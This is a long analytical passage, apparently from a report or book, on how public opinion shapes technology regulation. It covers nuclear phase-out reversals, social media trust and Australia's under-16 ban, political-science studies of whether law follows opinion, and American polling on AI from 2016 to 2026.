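By December 2026 at least three countries had abandoned a national phase-out. Sweden's parliament lifted its ban on replacing old reactors in 2010, before Fukushima, and removed the limit on the number of reactors in 2023. South Korea's president Yoon Suk-yeol reversed his predecessor's phase-out after winning the 2022 election. Belgium had passed a phase-out law in 2003. Within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, it decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years, and it repealed the law in May 2025. Japan never adopted a lasting, fixed phase-out, but in 2025 it dropped its official aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible.

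Swedish opinion had moved long before the law, since a large majority already wanted to keep the plants running in 1999.

 

In Japan, opinion and policy changed together. *Should Nuclear Energy be Supported or Banned by Governments?* reports that some months after the accident, about 70% of Japanese wanted nuclear power cut back or abolished, compared with 20–30% before it. In a yearly poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, support for restarting idle reactors rose from 38% in early 2022 to 51% in early 2023. The government announced its return to nuclear power between the two polls.

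The Swiss and Italian governments proposed reversing referendum decisions against nuclear power before voters had a chance to reconsider them. In August 2025, the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban that voters had approved in 2017, though opponents can demand a new vote on any such law. That October, Italy's government sent parliament a bill to allow reactors again, 14 years after voters rejected them.

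Elsewhere public opinion changed but policy did not. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, 74% of voters supported restarting it if it was safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Germany delayed its final closures by only three and a half months during the energy crisis. When the last three reactors shut down in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the decision was wrong. By then the operators had been planning for closure for more than a decade and had ordered no new fuel.

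## Social media, 2015 to 2026

Technology companies lost public support while nuclear power was regaining it. In 2015, 71% of Americans thought these companies had a positive effect on the country and 17% thought the effect was negative. By July 2019 the figures were 50% and 33%, according to Pew Research Center polls reported in the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. Pew found that positive views had fallen by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans.

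By 2024, Americans' opinion of technology companies had probably stopped falling for a while rather than recovered. In a January 2024 Pew poll, between 53% and 59% rated the companies positively, according to Construction Reporter's *Americans Unhappy with Corporations and Banks, But Remain Supportive of Small Businesses*. This looks like a recovery because nearly everyone seems to have picked a side in 2024, while in 2019, 18% called the companies' effect mixed or neutral or gave no opinion. Among people who picked a side, the positive share was 81% in 2015, 60% in 2019 and roughly 55% to 61% in 2024.

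Other survey questions show a continuing decline. Gallup found that the share of Americans with confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. The share with little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41% from 2025 to 2026. By then the same companies were also building AI systems, so social media may not explain the latest drop.

People kept using the products. In Pew's surveys, 68% of American adults used Facebook in early 2018, before the company's worst scandal, and 69% did in early 2019.

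### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had installed the personality quiz that collected the data, but Facebook had let the quiz gather information about their friends too.

In surveys by the Ponemon Institute, the share of Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, cite two more polls from after the disclosures. In the first, taken almost immediately, 56% of Americans named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, followed by Google at 5%. That gap is partly due to the news coverage, since anyone asked during the scandal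 would think of Facebook. The second poll is better evidence of a lasting effect because it was taken seven months later, in October. Only 22% of respondents trusted Facebook a fair amount or a lot with their data, compared with 49% for Amazon.

Yet in July 2018 Facebook ranked fifth worldwide in a brand index from the polling firm YouGov. The index covers quality, value and satisfaction as well as reputation. The comparison is rough because the index is international and the other polls are American, but it suggests that many people disliked how the company behaved and still liked its products.

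Some users may also have felt unable to leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted an average of $59 if everyone else stayed on, but were willing to pay $28 to have other students at their university leave with them. Most measures of satisfaction would count these students as happy customers, because they used the app every day and wanted compensation for losing it.

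### Users as political allies

Culpepper and Thelen argue that customers' attachment to large platforms protects the companies from regulation. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are glad when the government controls its prices. They love Lego but could manage without it. Customers of a large platform such as Google or Uber both like it and rely on it, so a politician who threatens it can expect voters to object. Fear of those objections protects the company even when it doesn't lobby.

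Users' alliance with a platform company can break when a dispute sets their interests directly against the company's, or when an event leads them to think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big platforms. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which had attracted many lobbyists but little public interest. Culpepper and Thelen credit the outrage over Snowden's disclosures with making the law considerably stronger. In Denmark, unions defeated Uber by focusing the debate on tax evasion by its drivers, partly through comic videos that drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

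Where the users live also matters. Uber's riders vote in the cities that regulate it, but most of Airbnb's guests are visitors. Mayors have therefore had less to fear from restricting Airbnb, and many have done so.

Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that these cases illustrate their argument rather than test it systematically. Their evidence that people prefer that companies regulate themselves is also narrow. In early 2018, 56% of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online, and 39% thought the government should. Many people who don't want the government to police speech might still want it to regulate the use of their data.

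The Facebook scandal helped bring about California's privacy law of June 2018, but the law went from draft to passage in a week because of a ballot deadline. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot, and legislators passed theirs on the last day he could withdraw it. California's legislature had limited new nuclear reactors in 1976 under similar pressure.

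### How the argument has held up

In the Good Authority interview *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, Thelen discussed two newer cases. In November 2020, about 59% of California voters approved a measure that let Uber and similar firms avoid treating their drivers as employees. The companies had spent about $200 million campaigning for the measure and had promoted it in their apps. Google similarly used its services in Australia to try to turn people against a bill that would make it pay for news. Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. Parliament softened the bill and then passed it.

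TikTok's users couldn't stop Congress from passing a ban, but politicians avoided taking the app away. In March 2024 TikTok urged Americans to telephone Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Calls flooded congressional offices, but the committee considering the bill approved it that day by 50 votes to 0, and it became law in April. Pew found that public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law. As with IVF in Alabama, the prospect of losing something familiar had more influence than an abstract debate about it.

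Culpepper and Thelen also predicted that courts and competition authorities would lead any lasting effort to limit the companies' power, because consumers "have short memories". The evidence since then is mixed. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but in November 2025 another refused to let the government break up Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Elected legislatures led the period's most popular restrictions, which concerned children.

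### From privacy to children

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied before leaving her job at Facebook. In one, the company's researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Such self-reports are weak evidence that Instagram caused harm, but the figure was damaging because it came from the company. A year later a British coroner found that online content had contributed to the death by self-harm of Molly Russell, who was 14. In January 2024 parents held up photographs of their dead children at a US Senate hearing, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stood and apologised to them.

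Two months after the hearing, the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers since about 2012. His proposal to keep children off social media until 16 drew wide attention (Perrino, 2026, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*). Other psychologists, such as Candice Odgers, replied that most studies had found small or inconsistent links and couldn't show that social media was the cause. In October 2024 more than 140 researchers told the Australian government that a ban was too blunt an instrument, but Parliament passed one the following month.

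The dispute had little effect partly because researchers were asking whether social media had harmed the average teenager, while legislators had heard about particular children who had encountered bullies, blackmailers or instructions for self-harm online. The harm to those children was clear without a study. A politician who supported an age limit also had little to lose if Haidt turned out to be wrong.

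Polls showed large majorities in favour of limiting children's use of social media. In 2023, 81% of American adults told Pew that children should need a parent's consent to open an account, compared with 46% of teenagers. Ipsos found in 2025 that an average of 71% of people across 30 countries would bar children under 14 from social media. In Australia, YouGov found that support for a ban for under-16s rose from 61% in August 2024 to 77% in November. The government had announced its plan in September and the main opposition party already favoured a ban, so some of that increase probably came from people following their leaders.

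### What bereaved parents changed

General worry about privacy had produced some laws, including Europe's and California's. Like the American privacy laws of the 1970s, they regulated how data was handled but did not restrict who could use the product. Privacy campaigners could seldom name anyone visibly hurt by the loss of Facebook profile data, while bereaved parents could describe their own child and what that child had seen, and few legislators wanted to argue with them.

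The parents' complaint also pointed to a remedy that burdened most voters very little. An age limit takes the apps away from people too young to vote and only requires adults to prove their age, whereas a strict privacy law might threaten the advertising that makes the apps free for everyone. Culpepper and Thelen's point about Airbnb applies here, since 14-year-olds can't vote in Australian elections, just as tourists can't vote in Barcelona's.

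American politicians could also agree about children when they agreed on little else about social media. The Benton Institute's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* reported that by February 2024, 78% of Americans thought social media companies had too much political power, but most Republicans also thought that major technology companies favoured liberals. Republicans mostly wanted the companies to remove fewer posts and Democrats wanted them to remove more, but the two parties could support an age limit without settling these disputes.

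Many parents had a practical reason to want a law keeping children off social media. If a mother keeps her son off while his friends stay on, he may be left out of their conversations. If the law keeps them all off, she can do so without leaving him out. The students in Bursztyn's study faced much the same problem.

Bereaved families disagreed about a ban, however. Molly Russell's father, Ian, opposed one in Britain and called for tougher rules on what the platforms show to children. The families persuaded politicians to treat social media as a child safety issue, but politicians chose the remedy, and an age limit was the easiest to explain.

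### Australia's ban for under-16s

The Australian law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do this can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, which children could get around by entering a false date of birth.

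Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. By March they had removed another 310,000, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*. The ban was less effective than these totals suggest. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, from just before the ban until about three months after it began.

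| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use, where the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the age limit | 68.6% | 68.1% |

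Australia has about two million children of these ages, so the fall in the first row represents roughly 200,000 children. The 4.7 million accounts removed must therefore have included many that were duplicates, unused or soon replaced. The law still lets children watch YouTube or TikTok without an account, so use fell even less than account ownership.

Few children needed to do anything clever to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Perrino reports that only 7% used a VPN, software that makes a person appear to be in another country. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety criticises some platforms for letting children repeat the same age check until they passed. It blames the companies rather than the law. As the regulator, it has an interest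 in that conclusion, but its own figures mostly support it.

Parents' support hardly moved even though the ban was working badly. After three months, 48% worried that the ban wouldn't work well for every child, including their own, so at least about one in six both supported it and had this worry. Parents may have been judging the aim more than the results. About half also said that the law made them feel supported as parents, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. But three months is a short time, and parents of children aged 10 to 15 may not think like the rest of the public.

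Because parents still supported the ban, the government had good reason to enforce it more strictly. In June 2026 it announced a plan to double the fines, as Euronews reported in *Fines doubled as teens outsmart Australia's world-first social media ban* (2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026).

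### Where the limits spread

By October 2026 more than 60 countries were formally considering age limits, according to Perrino, who tracks these laws at the Internet Society, a group that promotes an open internet. Only eleven had passed or introduced national restrictions: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Vietnam. Seven countries had bans in force. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies refused to check children's government identity documents.

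The list includes several governments that face little pressure from voters, so public opinion can't be the whole explanation. Perrino finds that politics and national security also motivated a minority of the governments. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa had rejected or opposed a full ban. The European Commission proposed banning social media for children under 13 and restricting it for those under 15, but Perrino sees a general preference for making the platforms safer over keeping children off them.

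In the United States, the states acted before Congress. Florida passed a law in 2024 that bars children under 14 from holding accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15, and a federal appeals court let the state enforce it in November 2025. Judges had blocked parental consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Georgia, mainly because the laws restricted free speech. Several states, including California, were considering limits in August 2026, according to an explainer in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), *Спроба відвернути дітей від соціальних мереж стала глобальною*. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill requiring platforms to protect children from harmful features, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it that year.

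American parents were as sympathetic as Australian ones, and their children had used the same apps, so the difference lay largely in the role of the courts. Technology companies used American courts to get around legislatures that had turned against them, as critics of nuclear power had done in the 1970s when Congress favoured that industry. The online forum Reddit and a rights group also went to court in Australia, where the High Court began hearing their challenges on 3 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Australia's constitution protects political communication only by implication, which gives the challengers a weaker legal basis than the First Amendment gives companies in the United States.

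## How often law follows public opinion

Most people in Australia and the United States wanted limits on children's use of social media, but only Australia passed a national ban. Two countries are too few to tell which outcome is more common, so political scientists have compared opinion with law on dozens or hundreds of issues at once, from taxes to abortion. Some conclude that law usually follows opinion and others that it hardly ever does, partly because they count different things.

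### Matches between opinion and law

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, used repeated questions in American polls from 1935 to 1979 to find 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly. They then checked how policy had changed by a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of the cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and not moved in 33%. When policy did change, it therefore matched the direction of opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance. The match was closest for large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues.

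This kind of congruence means that policy changes in the same direction as public opinion. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, gives the example of whether spending on space exploration declines when support for that spending declines. Spending could fall and still be far more than most people want. American nuclear policy after Three Mile Island would count as a match, since support for new plants fell and the rules became stricter, whether or not they became as strict as people wished.

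In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of how public opinion affects policy. He found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the relationships tested, and that the effect was stronger on salient issues. The effect stayed strong when researchers accounted for the activities of interest groups and political elites. But few of the studies had measured salience, and Burstein warned against generalising far beyond the issues they covered.

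Those issues are a biased sample because pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* started from hundreds of issues on the American national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, then looked for opinion data on them. Across that wider range, opinion had little or no relationship with what the government did. A study based on polls would probably miss decisions such as the rules for nanomaterials.

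In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state laws with estimates of public opinion in every American state on 39 policies, in areas including abortion, health care and education. Law agreed with the majority only about half the time, although opinion strongly predicted which states had which laws.

These two results can both be true. Suppose support for a law in ten states is 45%, 52%, 55%, 58%, 61%, 64%, 67%, 70%, 73% and 76%, and a state passes the law only if support exceeds 65%. Opinion then predicts perfectly which four states pass the law. But five other states have a majority in favour and no law, so the law matches majority opinion in only five of the ten states. Political scientists call the link between the level of support and the law responsiveness, and the match between the law and majority opinion congruence. Matsusaka (2025) warns that responsiveness is an unreliable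 guide to congruence.

*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips's work, used newer data to examine seven health and immigration policy questions. States were more likely to bring a law into line with public opinion when the majority was large, as one would expect if a bare majority weren't enough.

Individual legislators follow majority opinion somewhat more often than laws do. In the *Journal of Politics*, Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten states and found that they sided with the majority 66% of the time. One possible reason is that a bill blocked in committee never comes to a vote, so no legislator is counted as voting against the majority.

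### Whose opinion counts

A law can match majority opinion merely because better-off people wanted the same thing. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this with 1,779 policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated how many middle-income and affluent people supported each change, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Changes that one in five affluent people supported happened about 18% of the time, and those that four in five supported happened about 45% of the time. Interest groups mattered too, but the average citizen's views made almost no difference once Gilens and Page had accounted for interest groups and the affluent. In a reply to critics quoted by Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" on government.

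Several researchers have disputed this. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien pointed out in 2017 that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, adds that the "affluent" in these data are people at the 90th income percentile. In 2022, that meant a family income of just over $155,000, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Their preferences correlate at 0.94 with those of middle-income people and can't be taken as those of billionaires.

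To tell income groups apart, Gilens looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns's main objection is that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data.

| Who likes the policy more | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent people | 30% | 50% | 35% |
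| Affluent people | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Low-income people | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Low-income people | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among the policies that affluent people like more than low-income people do, a 20-point rise in low-income support goes with a 10-point rise in the chance of adoption. The same is true of the policies that low-income people like more. But across all four rows, the chance of adoption averages 35% at every level of low-income support, so low-income support appears to have no influence.

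But a government that listened only to the affluent would produce exactly this table if it gave each policy a chance of passing equal to 10% plus half its affluent support. Low-income support would still rise with adoption within each pair of rows, because affluent support rises there too. So the dispute is about why policies pass more often when affluent people support them more than low-income people do. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, says this sounds close to the usual understanding of Gilens's work. Enns replies that legislators can't be tracking the gap between two groups' opinions, so something else must explain the pattern. Legislators wouldn't need to track the gap, though, if they paid attention only to the affluent.

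Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't settle whether government responds more to one income group than another. But he finds that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for business and mass-based interest groups. It is therefore unproven that ordinary citizens have no influence. It is still reasonable to suspect that very rich people have a great deal, though this is largely untested. Whose preferences government follows may also depend on which party is in power. *Which groups win policy under each party?*, Grossmann's interview with the political scientist Agustin Markarian, reports that white voters get what they want more often when Republicans are in control, and not only because most of them are Republicans.

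### The thermostat

Influence also runs from policy back to opinion. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm. In his model

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their relative preference, or how much more they want. Most polls measure R, because they ask whether the government should do more or less.

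Suppose the strictness of the rules on some technology runs from 0 to 10, and a new law raises it from 3 to 5.

| Preferred strictness | Share of the public | Wants before the law | Wants after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | Less | Less |
| 4 | 30% | More | Less |
| 6 | 30% | More | More |
| 8 | 20% | More | More |

The share who want stricter rules falls from 80% to 50%, although nobody's ideal has changed. The average ideal stays at 5, so average R falls from 2 to 0. The public has got what it wanted, but a newspaper might report that it has lost interest in regulation.

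Soroka and Wlezien (2012) report in *Policy Representation* that publics respond to policy change in many areas and several countries, which gives politicians information about what people want and a reason to supply it. The model works only if people notice roughly what the government is doing, which is hard on technical subjects. People can also be wrong about current policy. If a scandal reveals that the rules were weaker than people had assumed, demand for stricter ones will rise even if neither the rules nor the public's ideal level of regulation has changed.

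Some of the nuclear polls look thermostatic. Fewer Americans wanted operations cut back once regulators began to tighten the rules after Three Mile Island, and German opinion had turned against the phase-out by the time the last reactors closed. But fading news coverage could explain the American change, and the energy crisis could explain the German one. Australian parents' steady support for the age limit on social media isn't evidence against the thermostatic model, because the regulator asked whether they supported the limit, not whether they wanted more restrictions.

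### Popular proposals that go nowhere

In Gilens and Page's data, a change that 80% of the public favoured happened within four years only about 43% of the time. One reason is that voters often aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeover rules are complicated, and few voters care about them. Managers could usually get the rules they preferred, because politicians relied on their expertise and often left the details to informal committees on which business was well represented. Culpepper argued that these advantages shrink when more voters care about an issue, because politicians then have to worry about votes.

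American atomic policy before 1970 fits this description well. But business can still win a highly public dispute, as Uber did in California after spending heavily on a ballot measure.

Culpepper later ran experiments in several countries with Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee to study how news might make people care about a quiet subject. Some participants read media coverage of bank scandals, which increased their support for stricter financial regulation, a subject so technical that people may have nonattitudes about it. Outside an experiment, people have to come across the story themselves, and they will probably hear the bank's side as well. Their interest also has to last until legislators act.

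A rule's opponents can be few but care about it more than everyone else does. Suppose a rule would save 50 million people $2 a year each and cost five companies $20 million a year each. The total savings equal the total costs, but each company has reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $2. Most people told pollsters they wanted labels on GM food, but American food and seed companies had this sort of motive to spend heavily against labeling.

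A bill also needs approval from several institutions. If the House, the Senate and the president would each back a popular bill 70% of the time, and decided independently, all three would back it only 34% of the time. In practice they influence one another, but the example shows how modest obstacles add up. President Bush vetoed two stem cell bills that Congress had passed, and in 2024 the House never voted on a child safety bill that the Senate had approved overwhelmingly. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* (2026) lists further obstacles to responsiveness, including tight budgets, federal organisation and incentives that outweigh politicians' wish to please the public.

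People who agree that a technology should be regulated may not agree on any particular law. Suppose 75% of the public wants to regulate social media. A third of them want companies to remove more false posts, a third want companies to remove fewer posts, and a third want only stronger privacy protections. If each group would rather have no law than a law that either of the other groups wants, each bill has the support of only 25% of the public. Americans have been divided in roughly this way over regulating social media, except on rules for children.

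When the public is divided and the legislature is slow to act, the existing rules determine whether a technology can go ahead. Each new GM crop in the European Union needed approval, so deadlock between governments kept crops out. Social media companies could launch without approval, and they carried on operating while Congress was deadlocked.

### When leaders shape opinion first

Even a perfect match between opinion and law wouldn't prove that opinion was the cause. Page and Shapiro looked at which changed first and concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. But Holmberg (1997), in *Dynamic Opinion Representation*, objects that they didn't examine how far political elites had shaped opinion beforehand. If a minister campaigns for a ban, public support then rises, and parliament later passes the ban, opinion will have changed before the law, even though the minister's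 campaign started the process.

Later work by two of the same researchers strengthens the objection. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), found that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators and experts had a strong effect, moving the public towards their views. Popular presidents tended to do the same, but unpopular ones didn't. Special interest groups tended to push people away from their views.

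Experiments can rule out the possibility that leaders were only following voters. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.* describes two in which state legislators in the Midwest sent constituents letters about their positions. The first involved one legislator and 395 voters, and the second involved seven other legislators and 1,057 voters. In the second, some letters argued at length for the legislator's position and others only briefly. Political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler, who ran the experiments, found that voters often adopted their legislator's position even when the letter offered little justification.

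Persuasion can't be the full explanation, because it should make people want more of whatever their government is doing, whereas in the thermostatic pattern they want less. Both can happen with the same policy, however. A government may win support for a law before passing it and then face less demand for the next one.

In the technology cases, leaders' influence is easiest to see where pollsters asked before and after an announcement. Most Australians already supported a social media ban before the government announced its plan, so the announcement may have enlarged the majority but can't have created it. In Japan, support for restarting reactors passed 50% only after the government announced a return to nuclear power, though rising energy prices may have persuaded both the government and the public. American biologists warned about recombinant DNA before most people had heard of it. Neither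 public demand nor political initiative explains all of these cases.

### Routes from opinion to restriction

Decisions about dual-promise technologies have come through several kinds of venue, and they didn't all need the same support from the public.

| Route | Example | Where opinion stood |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | German nuclear phase-out, 2011 | Opinion led: 62% wanted a phase-out before the accident |
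| Statute | EU law on new genomic techniques, 2026 (a loosening) | Producers and governments led, with little sign of public demand |
| Agency rule | American reactor rules after 1979 | Most people wanted stricter rules, and experts wrote them |
| Court ruling | Calvert Cliffs reactor case, 1971 | Critics led, while most people would accept a local plant |
| Referendum | Austrian vote on Zwentendorf, 1978 | Voters decided directly, with 50.5% against |
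| Local refusal | Shoreham plant, New York, 1983 | Opposition to nearby plants had grown since the early 1970s |
| Company withdrawal | GM ingredients in British shops, 1999 | Shoppers' unease led, against the government's wishes |

These are cases in which somebody acted, so they can't show how often mixed attitudes lead to restrictions. They suggest what support each route to restriction requires. A court needs a plaintiff with a legal argument, and public opinion may hardly matter. A supermarket needs only enough worried customers to threaten its sales. A county can obstruct a plant even if most people nationally would accept it.

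A law usually needs more than majority public support to pass. Germany's nuclear phase-out came only after an accident and a state election, and the American Privacy Act only after Watergate. In both cases the public already supported the change, but public opinion didn't determine when it happened. In the American case, it didn't determine what the law said either.

A referendum puts a question to voters even if legislators don't care about it. But people may vote for reasons other than the technology, as some Austrians did because they wanted Kreisky to resign.

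The clearest case of public opinion changing after policy was nuclear power in the early 1970s. Critics took their case to other institutions and broke the Atomic Energy Commission's control over policy while public support for new plants was still high. In Europe's dispute over GM food, public opinion mostly changed before policy did.

The routes also differ in how easy their results are to undo. Alabama's legislature took weeks to shield IVF clinics from a court ruling, while Italy's government took 14 years to challenge the result of a referendum on nuclear reactors.

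## Artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Few people then used anything they would have called artificial intelligence, but many already expected it to do damage. In January 2023, 73% of Americans thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, a share that had hardly changed since April 2015 (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*).

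Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) provides a good early baseline. In June 2018 they gave 2,000 Americans a short definition of AI with a few examples of its uses, then asked whether they supported developing it. Of those surveyed, 41% were in favour, 22% were against, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know. In addition, 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, close to the 88% of people in the European Union who had agreed in 2017. Few people would disagree with such a mild statement, so the figure is little guide to which rules they would accept.

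### The trend since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series of results.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
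| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, by contrast, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Pew asks about people's feelings and Gallup about AI's effects, and someone who expects equal amounts of harm and good may still feel more concerned than excited. People may have found chatbots useful in 2024 and 2025 and judged AI's effects more favorably without becoming enthusiastic, but neither pollster tested this. Both series ended within a point of their 2023 levels, although the technology had improved greatly.

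In Pew's surveys, the overall share of adults more concerned than excited about AI stayed roughly flat between 2023 and 2026, but age groups moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found that the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

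Polls on AI policy in the autumn of 2026 had fairly similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% in favour of less. Navigator is a progressive group, but its politics probably don't explain the result, because Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, also found nearly two-thirds of voters in favour of government regulation (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

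Public demand for AI regulation predates the alarm in Pew's figures. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in Britain between 2020 and October 2022. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to modern AI, came out a month later.

### How many people are ambivalent?

Pollsters who offer a middle answer get very different estimates of how many people have mixed views. In 2026, 52% told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 37% told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, and 26% told Navigator they were equally hopeful and anxious.

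*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that asked about AI's risks and benefits separately. The survey was conducted online in October 2025 with 2,519 American adults. On a five-point scale, 85.6% thought AI would be at least "somewhat" risky for society and 75.0% thought it would be at least "somewhat" beneficial. These shares add up to 160.6%, so at least 60.6% must have given both answers. The paper describes patterns broadly similar to those in the university's 2022 survey.

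Most of this ambivalence looks mild. 48.6% of respondents chose one of the top two answers for risk and 25.5% did for benefit, so at most about a quarter of the public can have expected both large risks and large benefits. Nearly half chose "somewhat", the middle of the scale, for AI's benefits. Some of them probably had no real opinion, since people without one tend to choose the middle answer.

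The same survey suggests that many people support AI research despite seeing risks. Of all respondents, 61.2% supported the research, so at least 46.8% both supported it and saw some risk to society. Fewer respondents, 46.5%, supported federal funding for it.

People were more worried about AI's risks to society than about its risks to themselves. Almost half (48.6%) thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be for them personally, almost the same as the 25.3% who expected it to be mostly or very beneficial to them. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar gap in attitudes about work. In May 2023, 64% of British adults expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their current job.

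People's hopes and fears about AI also concern different uses. When Navigator asked people to choose the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, 50% picked its effects on health and science. In turn, 44% chose safety and security, a category that included cyberattacks, scams and threats to humanity, as one of their two greatest concerns. Europeans in the 1990s similarly welcomed gene technology in medicines and rejected it in food. A person who wants AI to find new drugs and fears it will help criminals may not feel torn, since the right rules, if enforced, could give her the first without the second.

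### Why people who use AI want rules too

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. They asked whether AI would benefit the respondents and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. They then used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much each attitude depends on the others and on people's values.

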